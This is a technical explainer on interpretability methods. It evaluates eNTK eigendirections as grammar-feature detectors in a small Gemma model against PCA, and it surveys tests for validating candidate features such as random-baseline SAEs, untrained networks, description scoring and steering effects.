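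### From eigenvectors to one score per window

For each of Gemma's 18 layers, Lin computed the top 25 eigendirections of the layerwise eNTK for the MLP's output weights. This gave her 450 candidates. She chose these weights because they write directly to the residual stream and keep the computation manageable.

Gemma's vocabulary has 262,144 tokens, so an eigenvector of the flattened kernel would have 268 million entries. Lin instead used a smaller matrix whose eigenvectors have 640 entries per window, one for each coordinate of the residual stream. A length-preserving linear map turns these eigenvectors into eigenvectors of the larger kernel, so no information is lost.

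A candidate feature has to give each window one number, not 640. Lin arranged each eigenvector as a table with one row per window, took its singular value decomposition and kept only the first component. This component is the best approximation of the table by one list of window scores multiplied by one pattern of coordinates. Suppose three windows have the rows

(4, 2), (2, 1), (−2, −1).

Every row is a multiple of (2, 1), so multiplying the scores 4.47, 2.24 and −2.24 by the pattern (0.89, 0.45) reproduces the table exactly. Lin reports that most of each Gemma eigenvector lies along its first component, though the fit isn't exact.

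Each eigenvector corresponds to a change in the layer's weights. The pattern of coordinates determines which tokens' logits that change would raise or lower, and a window's score measures how strongly the window would respond.

Lin then split the windows at random into two halves. For each label, she used the first half to choose the eigendirection and sign with the highest AUROC, and she reports the AUROC of that choice on the second half. The split is important because the best of 450 candidates, each with two possible signs, can score well by chance. If all the scores were random, the best candidate for a part of speech would reach about 0.62 on the first half but only about 0.5 on the second. However, the eigenvectors come from all 1,024 windows, so the second half doesn't test whether a candidate works on new text.

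As a baseline, Lin took the top 25 PCA directions of the residual stream activations at each layer and chose among them in the same way.

### Results

In the main run, the eNTK beat PCA on 13 of the 14 labels. Lin repeated the experiment on three new random draws of windows. The infinitive label is missing from the last repeat because too few windows had it.

| Label of the predicted word | eNTK, main run | PCA, main run | Runs in which the eNTK scored higher | Layer of the best eNTK candidate, all runs |
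|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverb | 0.838 | 0.789 | 4 of 4 | 14–16 |
| Conjunction | 0.850 | 0.797 | 3 of 4 | 11–13 |
| Determiner | 0.758 | 0.717 | 4 of 4 | 15–17 |
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 | 4 of 4 | 12–16 |
| Pronoun | 0.803 | 0.752 | 4 of 4 | 13–17 |
| Proper noun | 0.943 | 0.922 | 4 of 4 | 12 |
| Punctuation | 0.889 | 0.864 | 2 of 4 | 13–16 |
| Verb | 0.968 | 0.934 | 4 of 4 | 12–16 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 | 3 of 4 | 14–16 |
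| Singular | 0.806 | 0.732 | 4 of 4 | 15–16 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 | 2 of 4 | 15–17 |
| Past tense | 0.957 | 0.951 | 4 of 4 | 16 |
| Finite verb (tied to a subject, as in "she walks") | 0.988 | 0.980 | 4 of 4 | 13–16 |
| Infinitive | 0.9995 | 0.983 | 3 of 3 | 15–16 |

The eNTK won 14 of 14 comparisons in the first repeat, 11 of 14 in the second and 11 of 13 in the third. Over all four runs, it won 49 of 55. The median gap was about 0.03 in its favour. Its largest win was 0.091, for infinitives in the first repeat, and its six losses ranged from 0.009 to 0.024.

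A single gap of 0.03 could easily be due to chance. The second half of the data has only about 64 windows for each part of speech, which gives an AUROC of 0.80 a standard error of about 0.03. Comparing two methods on the same windows removes some of this noise, but Lin doesn't report confidence intervals for the gaps. The infinitive scores probably depend on even fewer windows, since that label fell below the threshold of 30 in one repeat.

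The consistency across labels and runs is better evidence. It is still weaker than 55 independent tests, because the labels overlap (past tense, finite verb and infinitive all subdivide the verbs) and every run uses the same model and the same collection of stories. It seems safe to conclude that the eNTK has a small advantage over this baseline on this kind of text.

The quality of the candidates varies more between parts of speech than between methods. The best candidate for nouns is an almost perfect detector. The best one for determiners ranks a determiner window below a window of another kind about one time in four, which is far from the high sensitivity and specificity that Lin's definition of a feature requires. Information about determiners may be spread over several eigendirections, as information was in modular addition, and her test evaluates only one direction at a time.

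### Whether a researcher would find the candidates

Lin uses the labels to pick the best of 450 eigendirections, so the results show that the list contains good candidates for grammar, but not that a researcher without labels would find them. Lin gives the layer of each best direction but not its rank among the 25 from that layer, so it isn't clear whether the eigenvalues would have helped. The best layer also changes between runs for most labels. It was always 12 for proper nouns and 16 for past tense, but for verbs it was 15, 12, 16 and 14.

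Without labels, a researcher would have to read the windows with the highest scores and guess what they have in common. Lin does this for three eigendirections and shows the top 20 windows for each. For one direction from layer 15, the next word in the story is a past-tense verb after all 20 windows. The windows end differently, with endings such as "she", "smiled and", "her mom" and "he carefully", so no single word at the end explains the pattern. For another layer 15 direction, the next word is a noun after 19 windows and part of a name ("Little Girl") after the other.

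For the third candidate, from layer 16, the next word is an infinitive in all 20 windows, but 15 of them end in "to", so the candidate could mostly detect that word. The other five end in "didn't", "didn't even" or "can", which suggests something broader. A researcher could test the two explanations by adding windows in which "to" comes before a place, as in "they walked to the park". Only a detector for "to" would score these highly.

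Lin chose these three examples because they were especially easy to interpret. She doesn't report how many of the other 447 eigendirections make sense to a reader, which would be much better evidence of how useful the method is for exploration.

### Labels that describe the output

Another weakness, which Lin doesn't discuss, is that every label is a property of the word Gemma predicts, which the logits determine. The eNTK is built from gradients of the logits, so at a middle layer it reflects how later layers turn that layer's output into a prediction. PCA on the same layer's activations lacks this information.

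At the last layer, the activations that PCA analyses determine the logits, but PCA ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, whether or not those directions affect the logits. The eNTK may have outperformed PCA only because it favours directions that affect the output, and all the labels in this test concern the output.

The choice of activations may also have helped. For the MLP's output weights, the activation part of the layerwise kernel compares MLP neuron activations, whereas Lin's baseline uses the residual stream. In the last layer, the gradient part is the same for every pair of windows, apart from the effect of normalisation steps, so the comparison is essentially between PCA on neurons and PCA on the residual stream.

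Four baselines would help to separate these explanations:

| Baseline | What it uses | What a tie with the eNTK would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Uncentred PCA on the MLP neurons | The kernel's activation part | The advantage came from using neurons instead of the residual stream |
| PCA on the logits | The model's output | Labels of this kind can be found from the output alone |
| PCA on output-weighted activations | Activations and their average effect on the logits | Gradients for individual windows add little |
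| Eigenvectors of the gradient part | The kernel without its activation part | The activations add little |

PCA on the logits is cheap. If r and r′ are the final residual streams for two windows, after normalisation, and W_U is the unembedding matrix, the squared distance between their logits is

‖W_U r − W_U r′‖² = (r − r′)ᵀ W_UᵀW_U (r − r′).

The researcher can therefore work with the 640-by-640 matrix W_UᵀW_U instead of storing 262,144 logits for each window. For output-weighted activations, the researcher would compute the Jacobian J of the logits with respect to a layer's activations h on each window, average JᵀJ over the windows to get a matrix M, and run PCA on M^½h. This weighting would remove directions that have no effect on the logits, however much the activations vary along them.

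We have some reason to expect PCA on the logits to do well. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that linguistic structure emerges from a matrix that records only which words follow which contexts in the training text. If grammatical categories are visible in that matrix, they may also be visible in a model's next-word scores.

A researcher could also keep Lin's method but use different labels, such as whether the main character of a TinyStories story is a person or an animal. Many predicted words don't reveal this, so a better result for the eNTK would be harder to attribute to its closeness to the output.

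### The missing comparison with sparse autoencoders

Lin left out sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because her dataset contains only about 65,000 tokens, which is probably too few to train one. She sees the eNTK's ability to work with so little data as an advantage. Her reason for leaving out SAEs is sound as far as training is concerned, since researchers normally train them on hundreds of millions to billions of tokens.

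But a researcher wouldn't need to train one. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes ready-made sparse autoencoders for every layer of several Gemma 3 models, including the 270-million-parameter model. The autoencoders cover both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions, according to *gemma scope 2 4b it*, a Google download page for the collection. A researcher could run them on Lin's 1,024 windows, choose 25 latents per layer without using the labels, for example by highest average activation, and apply the same test.

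This comparison would show whether the eNTK finds anything that an existing dictionary lacks. It would not fairly compare how much data each method needs, because the autoencoders have already learned from far more text, but that question matters less to someone who wants to study Gemma. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) lists the relationship between kernel features and SAE features as an open question, including whether kernels could capture structure that SAEs cannot.

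### Stated limits and later work

Lin acknowledges several limits. The model and dataset are small, and the stories are unusually simple. She looked at one weight matrix per layer, although a feature might depend on several matrices or layers together. She used gradients only for the next token, not for later ones. Her results are also correlational, since she hasn't shown that an intervention based on an eigendirection changes what the model does.

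As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Gemma experiment or extended its search for grammar features to a larger model. The computation is possible on somewhat larger models. *The Global Empirical NTK* (2026) computes a related kernel, for a model's hidden states instead of its outputs, on Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. The method avoids storing the full matrix, and its results agree with a direct calculation to within a relative error of 10⁻⁴. The experiment tested a formula for the kernel and did not search for features.

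The top 25 eigendirections may not be enough for a larger model. According to *Spectral Reach* (2026), scaling up a network moves it further into the tail of the spectrum, where eigenvalues are small. The paper's direct check, on a 3.8-million-parameter language model with one story and 40 vocabulary entries, found a moderate shift towards smaller eigenvalues during training. If this shift continues in larger models, a fixed-length list might miss more of what they learn.

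*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) comes closer to Lin's question, but in a toy network that adds modulo 97. The leading eigenvectors of its eNTK became waves, and much of this happened after training accuracy had reached its maximum. The paper averaged the kernel over all inputs with the same answer before computing the eigenvectors, so they could depend only on the answer. The experiment therefore couldn't have found waves in the separate inputs.

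The most relevant evidence on interventions comes from *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026), although it didn't study the eNTK. Drechsel and Herbold chose a set of concepts in advance and built one direction for each, using matched pairs such as the same sentence continued with "she" or "he". In the simplest version, they averaged the difference between the two members across each concept's pairs. They did this with activations, with gradients with respect to activations, and with gradients with respect to weights.

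Across 15 tasks and ten language models, activations were best for detecting a concept, and gradients were best for changing the model's behaviour. Gradients with respect to activations provided most of the benefit for changing behaviour, so a researcher needn't edit the weights to get it. The detection result doesn't contradict Lin's, because the activation methods had access to the word "she" or "he" itself, while the gradient methods worked from the text before it. Lin tested only detection, so if the same pattern holds for kernels, her comparison may have missed the advantage of gradients for changing behaviour.

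Taking a small step along an eigenvector's weight change and measuring the outputs on the same 1,024 windows would only confirm the calculation, because the kernel's definition already implies that the outputs will change in proportion to the eigenvector. Measuring the effect of the same step on new stories, or editing the activations instead, would be more informative.

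## Testing whether a candidate deserves trust

Lin's best eigendirection for nouns has an AUROC of 0.994, but a researcher can't tell from that score whether Gemma uses the direction, or whether the same search would have succeeded in a network that had learned nothing. The table lists other tests that address these doubts, roughly from least to most effort. The order depends on the method, since a researcher can recompute eigenvectors quickly but has to retrain a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

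| Test | Failure it detects | Sign of failure | What passing leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | The best of many candidates fits by luck | The score drops on new inputs | Whether the candidate tracks the property or something that accompanies it |
| Shuffled labels | The search can fit any labels | Shuffled labels give similar scores | Whether the network uses the candidate |
| Random directions | Almost any direction would do | Random directions give similar scores | Whether mixtures of the candidates would do as well |
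| Scoring a description | The description is wrong | It doesn't predict where the candidate is active | Whether the candidate affects the output |
| Untrained network | The pattern comes from the text or the architecture | An untrained copy gives similar scores | Whether the pattern matters to the output |
| Repeated runs | The list depends on chance | Candidates don't reappear | Whether the network uses the stable ones |
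| Intervention | The network ignores the candidate | Changing it has no effect | Whether it is one of the network's own units |

### Shuffled labels and random directions

To check a probe, a researcher can shuffle the labels and train a second probe on them. If the second probe also fits its training inputs perfectly, the first probe's fit is not evidence that it found the property. The shuffled labels must keep the original proportions because these affect how accurate a probe can be without detecting the property. When only 2% of inputs have the property, a probe that always outputs "no" is right 98% of the time.

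A harder version gives each word its own random label, so "dog" might always count as positive and "cat" as negative. The labels are meaningless, but a probe can still do well on new text by memorising each word's label. If the probe scores 85% on these labels and 90% on the real ones, most of its success could come from memorising.

An SAE has no labels to shuffle, but a researcher can replace parts of it with random values. Korznikov and colleagues did this with SAEs of 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted kinds:

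- A **frozen decoder** keeps its random starting directions while the encoder learns.
- A **frozen encoder** keeps its random weights, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.
- A **soft-frozen decoder** can move, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

In the main comparisons, restricted SAEs scored close to fully trained ones. They explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for fully trained SAEs, and scored 0.87 versus 0.90 on how well descriptions predicted their latents' activity. They scored 0.69 versus 0.72 on detecting a concept with a single latent, and slightly higher on a test of editing facts, at 0.73 versus 0.72.

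The soft-frozen SAEs are only partly random, because a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction and still reach 0.6 with any perpendicular direction that training pushes it towards. The fully frozen decoder is a stricter baseline, and its clearly worse results show that the learned directions contribute something. It explained only 58% of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for trained SAEs.

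The frozen encoder is the more relevant baseline for detecting concepts, because the encoder computes the latent activations. With 225 active latents per input, this baseline scored 0.65, compared with 0.70 for the trained SAE and 0.50 for guessing. Random encoder directions therefore gave three quarters of the trained SAE's advantage over chance.

The low recovery rate that Korznikov and colleagues reported for artificial data depends strongly on the SAE design. Their data had 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE recovered only 3 of the 3,200 but still explained about 67% of the variance, so a researcher who looks only at the reconstruction could miss the failure. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7% to 9%, almost all of them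 the most common features.

### An untrained copy of the network

Random directions in a trained network are still applied to activations that training has shaped, so finding out what training contributed requires repeating the analysis on a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on each trained model, on the same model before training, and on copies with every weight matrix redrawn at random with the same mean and variance. As a further control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's vector.

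A language model then described 100 latents from each SAE and tried to recognise from the descriptions where the latents were active. In the largest model, scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random weights was larger in small models.

The likely reason is that text itself has sparse structure, before any learning. If the input vectors are x = Dz, where z lists a few active features and D holds their directions, then multiplying by random weights W gives (WD)z, which contains the same features along new directions. In samples from the randomised networks, one latent responded to the word "small" and another to "tasks". These latents are easy to describe, even though the network has learned nothing about sizes or tasks.

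Another measure did distinguish trained from randomised models. Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of each latent's activity over tokens, which is 0 bits if a latent responds to one token and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight. The entropy rose in the later layers of trained models but stayed low in randomised ones. Some latents in trained models responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues claim only that average description scores can fail to show that SAEs learn more from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing more from them.

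The same control is useful for kernels. In Lin's MLP for modular addition, only the lower block of eigendirections passes it.

### Stability across seeds and datasets

Because many SAE latents don't recur from one seed to the next, Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability alongside reconstruction error. The overlap between seeds can fall steeply as dictionaries grow. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 91.8% of latents matched across seeds in a dictionary of 512, 87.0% in one of 4,096 and 54.5% in one of 32,768. The largest SAE also allowed twice as many active latents, so size may not explain the whole drop. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes a 15-latent SAE, trained on whole sentences, in which 93.3% of latents matched across five seeds. Using a smaller dictionary is therefore one way to get a stable list of latents,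 but each latent then has to cover more.

Gerasimov and colleagues compared the subspaces of unstable latents from different runs. They took the main axes of one run's unstable latents and measured how much of the variation among another run's unstable latents those axes captured. Such a comparison needs a baseline, because large subspaces overlap by chance. In a 768-dimensional layer, projecting a vector from one random 384-dimensional subspace onto another preserves half of its squared length on average.

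PCA and kernel eigenvectors don't depend on a seed, so changing the data is more informative for these methods. A researcher could compute candidates from two separate sets of texts, extend both lists to a third set of texts and correlate the scores. Retraining the network, as Pearce and colleagues did with their digit classifiers, takes much more computation, but it shows whether the candidate reflects the task or is specific to one network.

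### Scoring a description

Once a candidate has a description in words, someone has to check it. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open-source tools for studying language models, tested two cheap ways of doing so, in which a language model reads the description and classifies examples:

- In **detection**, it judges whether the latent is active anywhere in a passage. EleutherAI used 50 passages covering the whole range from weak to strong activations, and 20 random passages in which the latent was inactive.
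- In **fuzzing**, each passage has some words marked, and the model judges whether they are the ones on which the latent is active.

The average of the detection and fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the score from simulation, an older method that predicts an activation for every token. At July 2024 prices, detection or fuzzing cost about $125 per million latents with a small commercial model, compared with $4,700 for simulation.

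These tests are better at catching descriptions that are too narrow than ones that are too broad. Suppose a latent is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". It is active in 20 of 1,000 passages, and another 80 contain "stop" in other contexts. The description "the word stop" covers every active passage, but only 20% of the passages it matches are active. In a detection test with 20 random inactive passages, though, about 18 of them wouldn't contain "stop". The description would correctly classify all the active passages and 92% of the inactive ones, for a balanced accuracy of 96%.

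Harder counterexamples can expose a mistaken description of a latent. EleutherAI tried using passages that activate latents with similar directions. They also had a language model write ten new passages from each description, and for many descriptions it wrote passages that didn't activate the latent.

The choice of examples affects the description as well as the score. EleutherAI found that descriptions based only on a latent's strongest activations were too narrow and predicted its weaker ones poorly. Lin's interpretations of three Gemma eigendirections used only the top 20 windows, so they may also be too narrow.

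Some useful candidates will fail detection because their role has little to do with the current text. Detection tests whether a description fits the text on which a latent is active. One latent in a Pythia model was active on a mixture of prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation, with no visible pattern, but its direction raised the scores of "her", "she" and "herself". The description "makes female pronouns more likely" may be correct, but detection doesn't test a latent's effect on the output.

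### Reading a feature and changing it

To learn what a candidate does, a researcher can measure its indirect effect by changing it. This raises a complication, because the best direction for reading a feature can differ from the best direction for changing it. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores feature 1 along (1, 0) and feature 2 along (0.6, 0.8). If their strengths are f₁ and f₂, the activations are

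h = f₁(1, 0) + f₂(0.6, 0.8).

Reading along (1, 0) gives f₁ + 0.6f₂, so feature 2 interferes. Reading along (1, −0.75) gives exactly f₁, because that direction is perpendicular to feature 2's direction, (0.6, 0.8). Likewise, reading along (0, 1.25) gives exactly f₂.

Adding (1, 0) raises f₁ by 1 and leaves f₂ unchanged. Adding the reading direction (1, −0.75) instead raises f₁ by 1.56 and lowers f₂ by 0.94. Steering with a perfect probe for feature 1 would therefore almost remove feature 2 from an input where its strength was 1.

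This assumes that later layers read the strengths exactly. If they instead take dot products with (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the answer reverses. Adding (1, −0.75) then changes the first reading by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, while adding (1, 0) changes both. You can't tell which case applies from one layer's activations alone, because it depends on the weights that follow.

A candidate that fails as a steering direction may still be a good detector, because the best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the best one for changing behaviour. SAEs allow for this difference by learning separate encoder and decoder directions. The difference may also help to explain why Drechsel and Herbold found activations better for detecting a concept and gradients better for changing behaviour.

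### Effects that don't identify a unit

Successful steering is also ambiguous, because a direction can work just by overlapping with one that the network uses. If later layers respond only to the component along a direction u, adding 5 units of a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to u has the same effect as adding 3 units of u. Researchers therefore need to compare the candidate's effect with the effects of adding the same amount of other directions.

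Korznikov and colleagues used an editing test that also measures whether an edit is selective. A researcher might swap latents between "Paris" and "Tokyo" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the target fact and at preserving the others. Frozen random decoders still scored 0.57 to 0.62, so even a selective edit doesn't establish that the network itself uses the directions involved.

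The network may also compensate for the damage. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare this with research on zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts the bird's song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Language models also compensate for disabled attention heads, to a degree that varies by input.

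To identify what a component does, Hu and colleagues recommend stating the proposed operation in advance and predicting which later quantities should change and which shouldn't. If a candidate is supposed to represent whether a word is singular or plural, changing the candidate should alter the verb's ending but not its tense.

### A dictionary built from known answers

Where researchers already understand a task, they can build a good dictionary by hand and use it as a standard. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) does this for sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". GPT-2 Small should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Earlier work had identified the attention heads involved and three properties they use: the indirect object's name, the repeated name, and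 which of the two names comes first.

Makelov and colleagues gave each value of each property a vector. The vector for "indirect object is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where that is true, minus the average over all sentences. They then approximated any activation as

overall average + vector for the indirect object + vector for the repeated name + vector for the order.

They put this supervised dictionary and several SAEs through three tests, measuring the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one:

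1. **Sufficiency.** Replace the activations with their reconstructions. The preference should survive.
2. **Necessity.** Keep only the overall average and the reconstruction error. The preference should disappear.
3. **Control.** To change Mary to Anna, subtract Mary's vector and add Anna's. The model should make the same prediction as when it receives the real activations from a sentence about Anna.

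In the control test, each edit could remove one SAE latent and add another. Makelov and colleagues also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced. Otherwise, an SAE with a separate latent for every combination of names and order could pass without separating these properties, because an edit could swap one complete sentence's latent for another's.

The older SAE design did well on sufficiency and necessity when trained on sentences from the task, but was much worse than the supervised dictionary at control. SAEs trained on ordinary web text did poorly on all three tests. Newer designs, especially TopK, gave the best results and were competitive with the supervised dictionary at control. They did best when the researchers chose the latents that suited each edit rather than those that best matched a description. Freezing the decoder at random values made control significantly worse.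 Korznikov and colleagues also found weaker editing with fully frozen decoders.

The successful SAEs had been trained on the task's own sentences, and the TopK SAEs in this test used three active latents per activation, the same number as the supervised dictionary. A researcher exploring an unfamiliar behaviour wouldn't know which sentences to train on or how many latents to use. The standard also depends on choosing the right properties, which is feasible here because the sentences all follow a template and researchers had already studied the circuit.

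### Counting the weights behind a direction

An exploratory experiment on GPT-2 Small took a different approach and asked how much of the network goes into computing a candidate. It used the local learning coefficient, a quantity from singular learning theory. Start from weights with the lowest possible loss and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is less than ε higher. For small ε, and ignoring a logarithmic factor,

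V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ,

where c is a constant and the exponent λ is the coefficient. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the permitted region is a disc with area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is only w₁², the second weight can change freely and the area is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. A larger coefficient means that more of the weights have to stay in place.

To apply this to one direction, the researchers defined the output as the position of the activations along it, with values below a threshold set to zero. The loss was the squared difference between that output under changed weights and under the original ones. They estimated λ for 500 SAE latents and 500 random directions in layer 9:

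| Measure | Random directions, mean (standard deviation) | SAE latents, mean (standard deviation) | Error of the best single cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient for the direction's own value | 21.9 (2.5) | 60.7 (15.2) | 0.4% |
| Coefficient for the effect on the model's output | 47.8 (1.3) | 52.7 (2.7) | 8.5% |

A random direction's value depended on fewer weights than a real feature's, even though a random direction mixes many features and so might be expected to depend on more. The researchers suggested that every direction picks up some background influence from correlated features, while a real feature also has a circuit of its own.

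A much simpler test separated the two groups nearly as well, with an error of 1%. The test was to set a direction to its average value on the 16 inputs where it was most active and measure the change in the model's predictions. The coefficient is also hard to estimate. The researchers picked the settings by hand from a sweep and modified the loss to keep the calculation stable.

Random directions are a weak baseline because real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Random mixtures of SAE latents would be a stronger baseline. If the mixtures had coefficients as high as those of individual latents, the test would show that the latents lie in an important subspace, but not that each one is a separate unit.

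This clear separation is compatible with the near-ties that Korznikov and colleagues found, because their restricted SAEs could learn an encoder or decoder around the random part, whereas this experiment tested random directions on their own. Learned directions can differ greatly from random ones even when the usual scores are similar.

This is also a reason to be cautious about shared benchmarks. Korznikov and colleagues took their concept-detection test from SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, and their editing test from RAVEL, another benchmark. A high rank among SAEs on such tests doesn't show that SAE latents are better units than neurons or kernel eigendirections. To test that, a benchmark would have to give every kind of unit the same data, number of candidates and random baselines.

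### The best of many candidates

The number of candidates matters because a researcher usually reports the best one. The table gives the expected best AUROC when half of the inputs have a property and the candidates are pure noise, independent of one another.

| Candidates searched | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 100,000 | 0.75 | 0.58 |

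An AUROC of 0.75 on 100 inputs would be impressive for a direction chosen in advance, but the best of 100,000 directions could reach it by chance. Held-out data, which Lin used in her Gemma test, corrects for this selection effect, because a candidate that scored well only by chance has an expected AUROC of 0.50 on new inputs.

The correction works only if the researcher doesn't use the second set to make the choice. If a researcher tries 20 versions of a method and reports the best score on 100 held-out inputs, that score will be about 0.61 even when every candidate is useless. The chosen version then needs to be tested on a third set. When there is too little data to split, the researcher can shuffle the labels many times, repeat the whole search each time and count how often the best shuffled score beats the real one.

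Korznikov and colleagues point out that some latents in a large dictionary will match a concept by chance. Held-out data won't reveal all of these matches, because a random direction that happens to lie close to a concept's direction will also detect the concept on new inputs. In 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 73,728 random directions to a given one has a cosine similarity of only about 0.09. But if nearly all the variation in the activations lies in 50 dimensions, that similarity is about 0.55. Comparing the best-matching latent with the best of an equally large set of random directions shows whether its match could be due to chance.

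### What each kind of evidence licenses

Joshi and colleagues sort evidence into three levels, and argue that evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at the next. In their refusal example, correlations show only that refusal can be decoded from a layer. Interventions can show that changing the layer changes how often the model refuses, under the conditions tested. They don't show that the researcher has found the only refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for new attempts to get around refusal. A counterfactual claim is about a single prompt, for example that a certain change would have made the model refuse a request it had answered.

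By this standard, even a description that accurately predicts a latent's activity is only evidence of correlation. Disabling a circuit gives evidence about the effect of that intervention, but this alone doesn't establish that the circuit is the key cause of a behaviour.

Hu and colleagues distinguish causal evidence that a component affects the output from evidence that it performs the operation a researcher attributes to it. They also note that knowing each component's role still doesn't explain how the components depend on one another.

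Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that matching the network's output isn't enough either. One program might square 3 by computing 3 × 3, and another by adding 1 + 3 + 5. Both give the same answer for every whole number, but only the second computes 1 and 4 before reaching 9. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation "explanatorily faithful" if its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer.

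To make that comparison, a researcher must first decide which quantities in the activations correspond to the steps, which requires candidate features. The features and the explanation therefore have to be tested together. Hu and colleagues propose treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and revisiting it once there is evidence.
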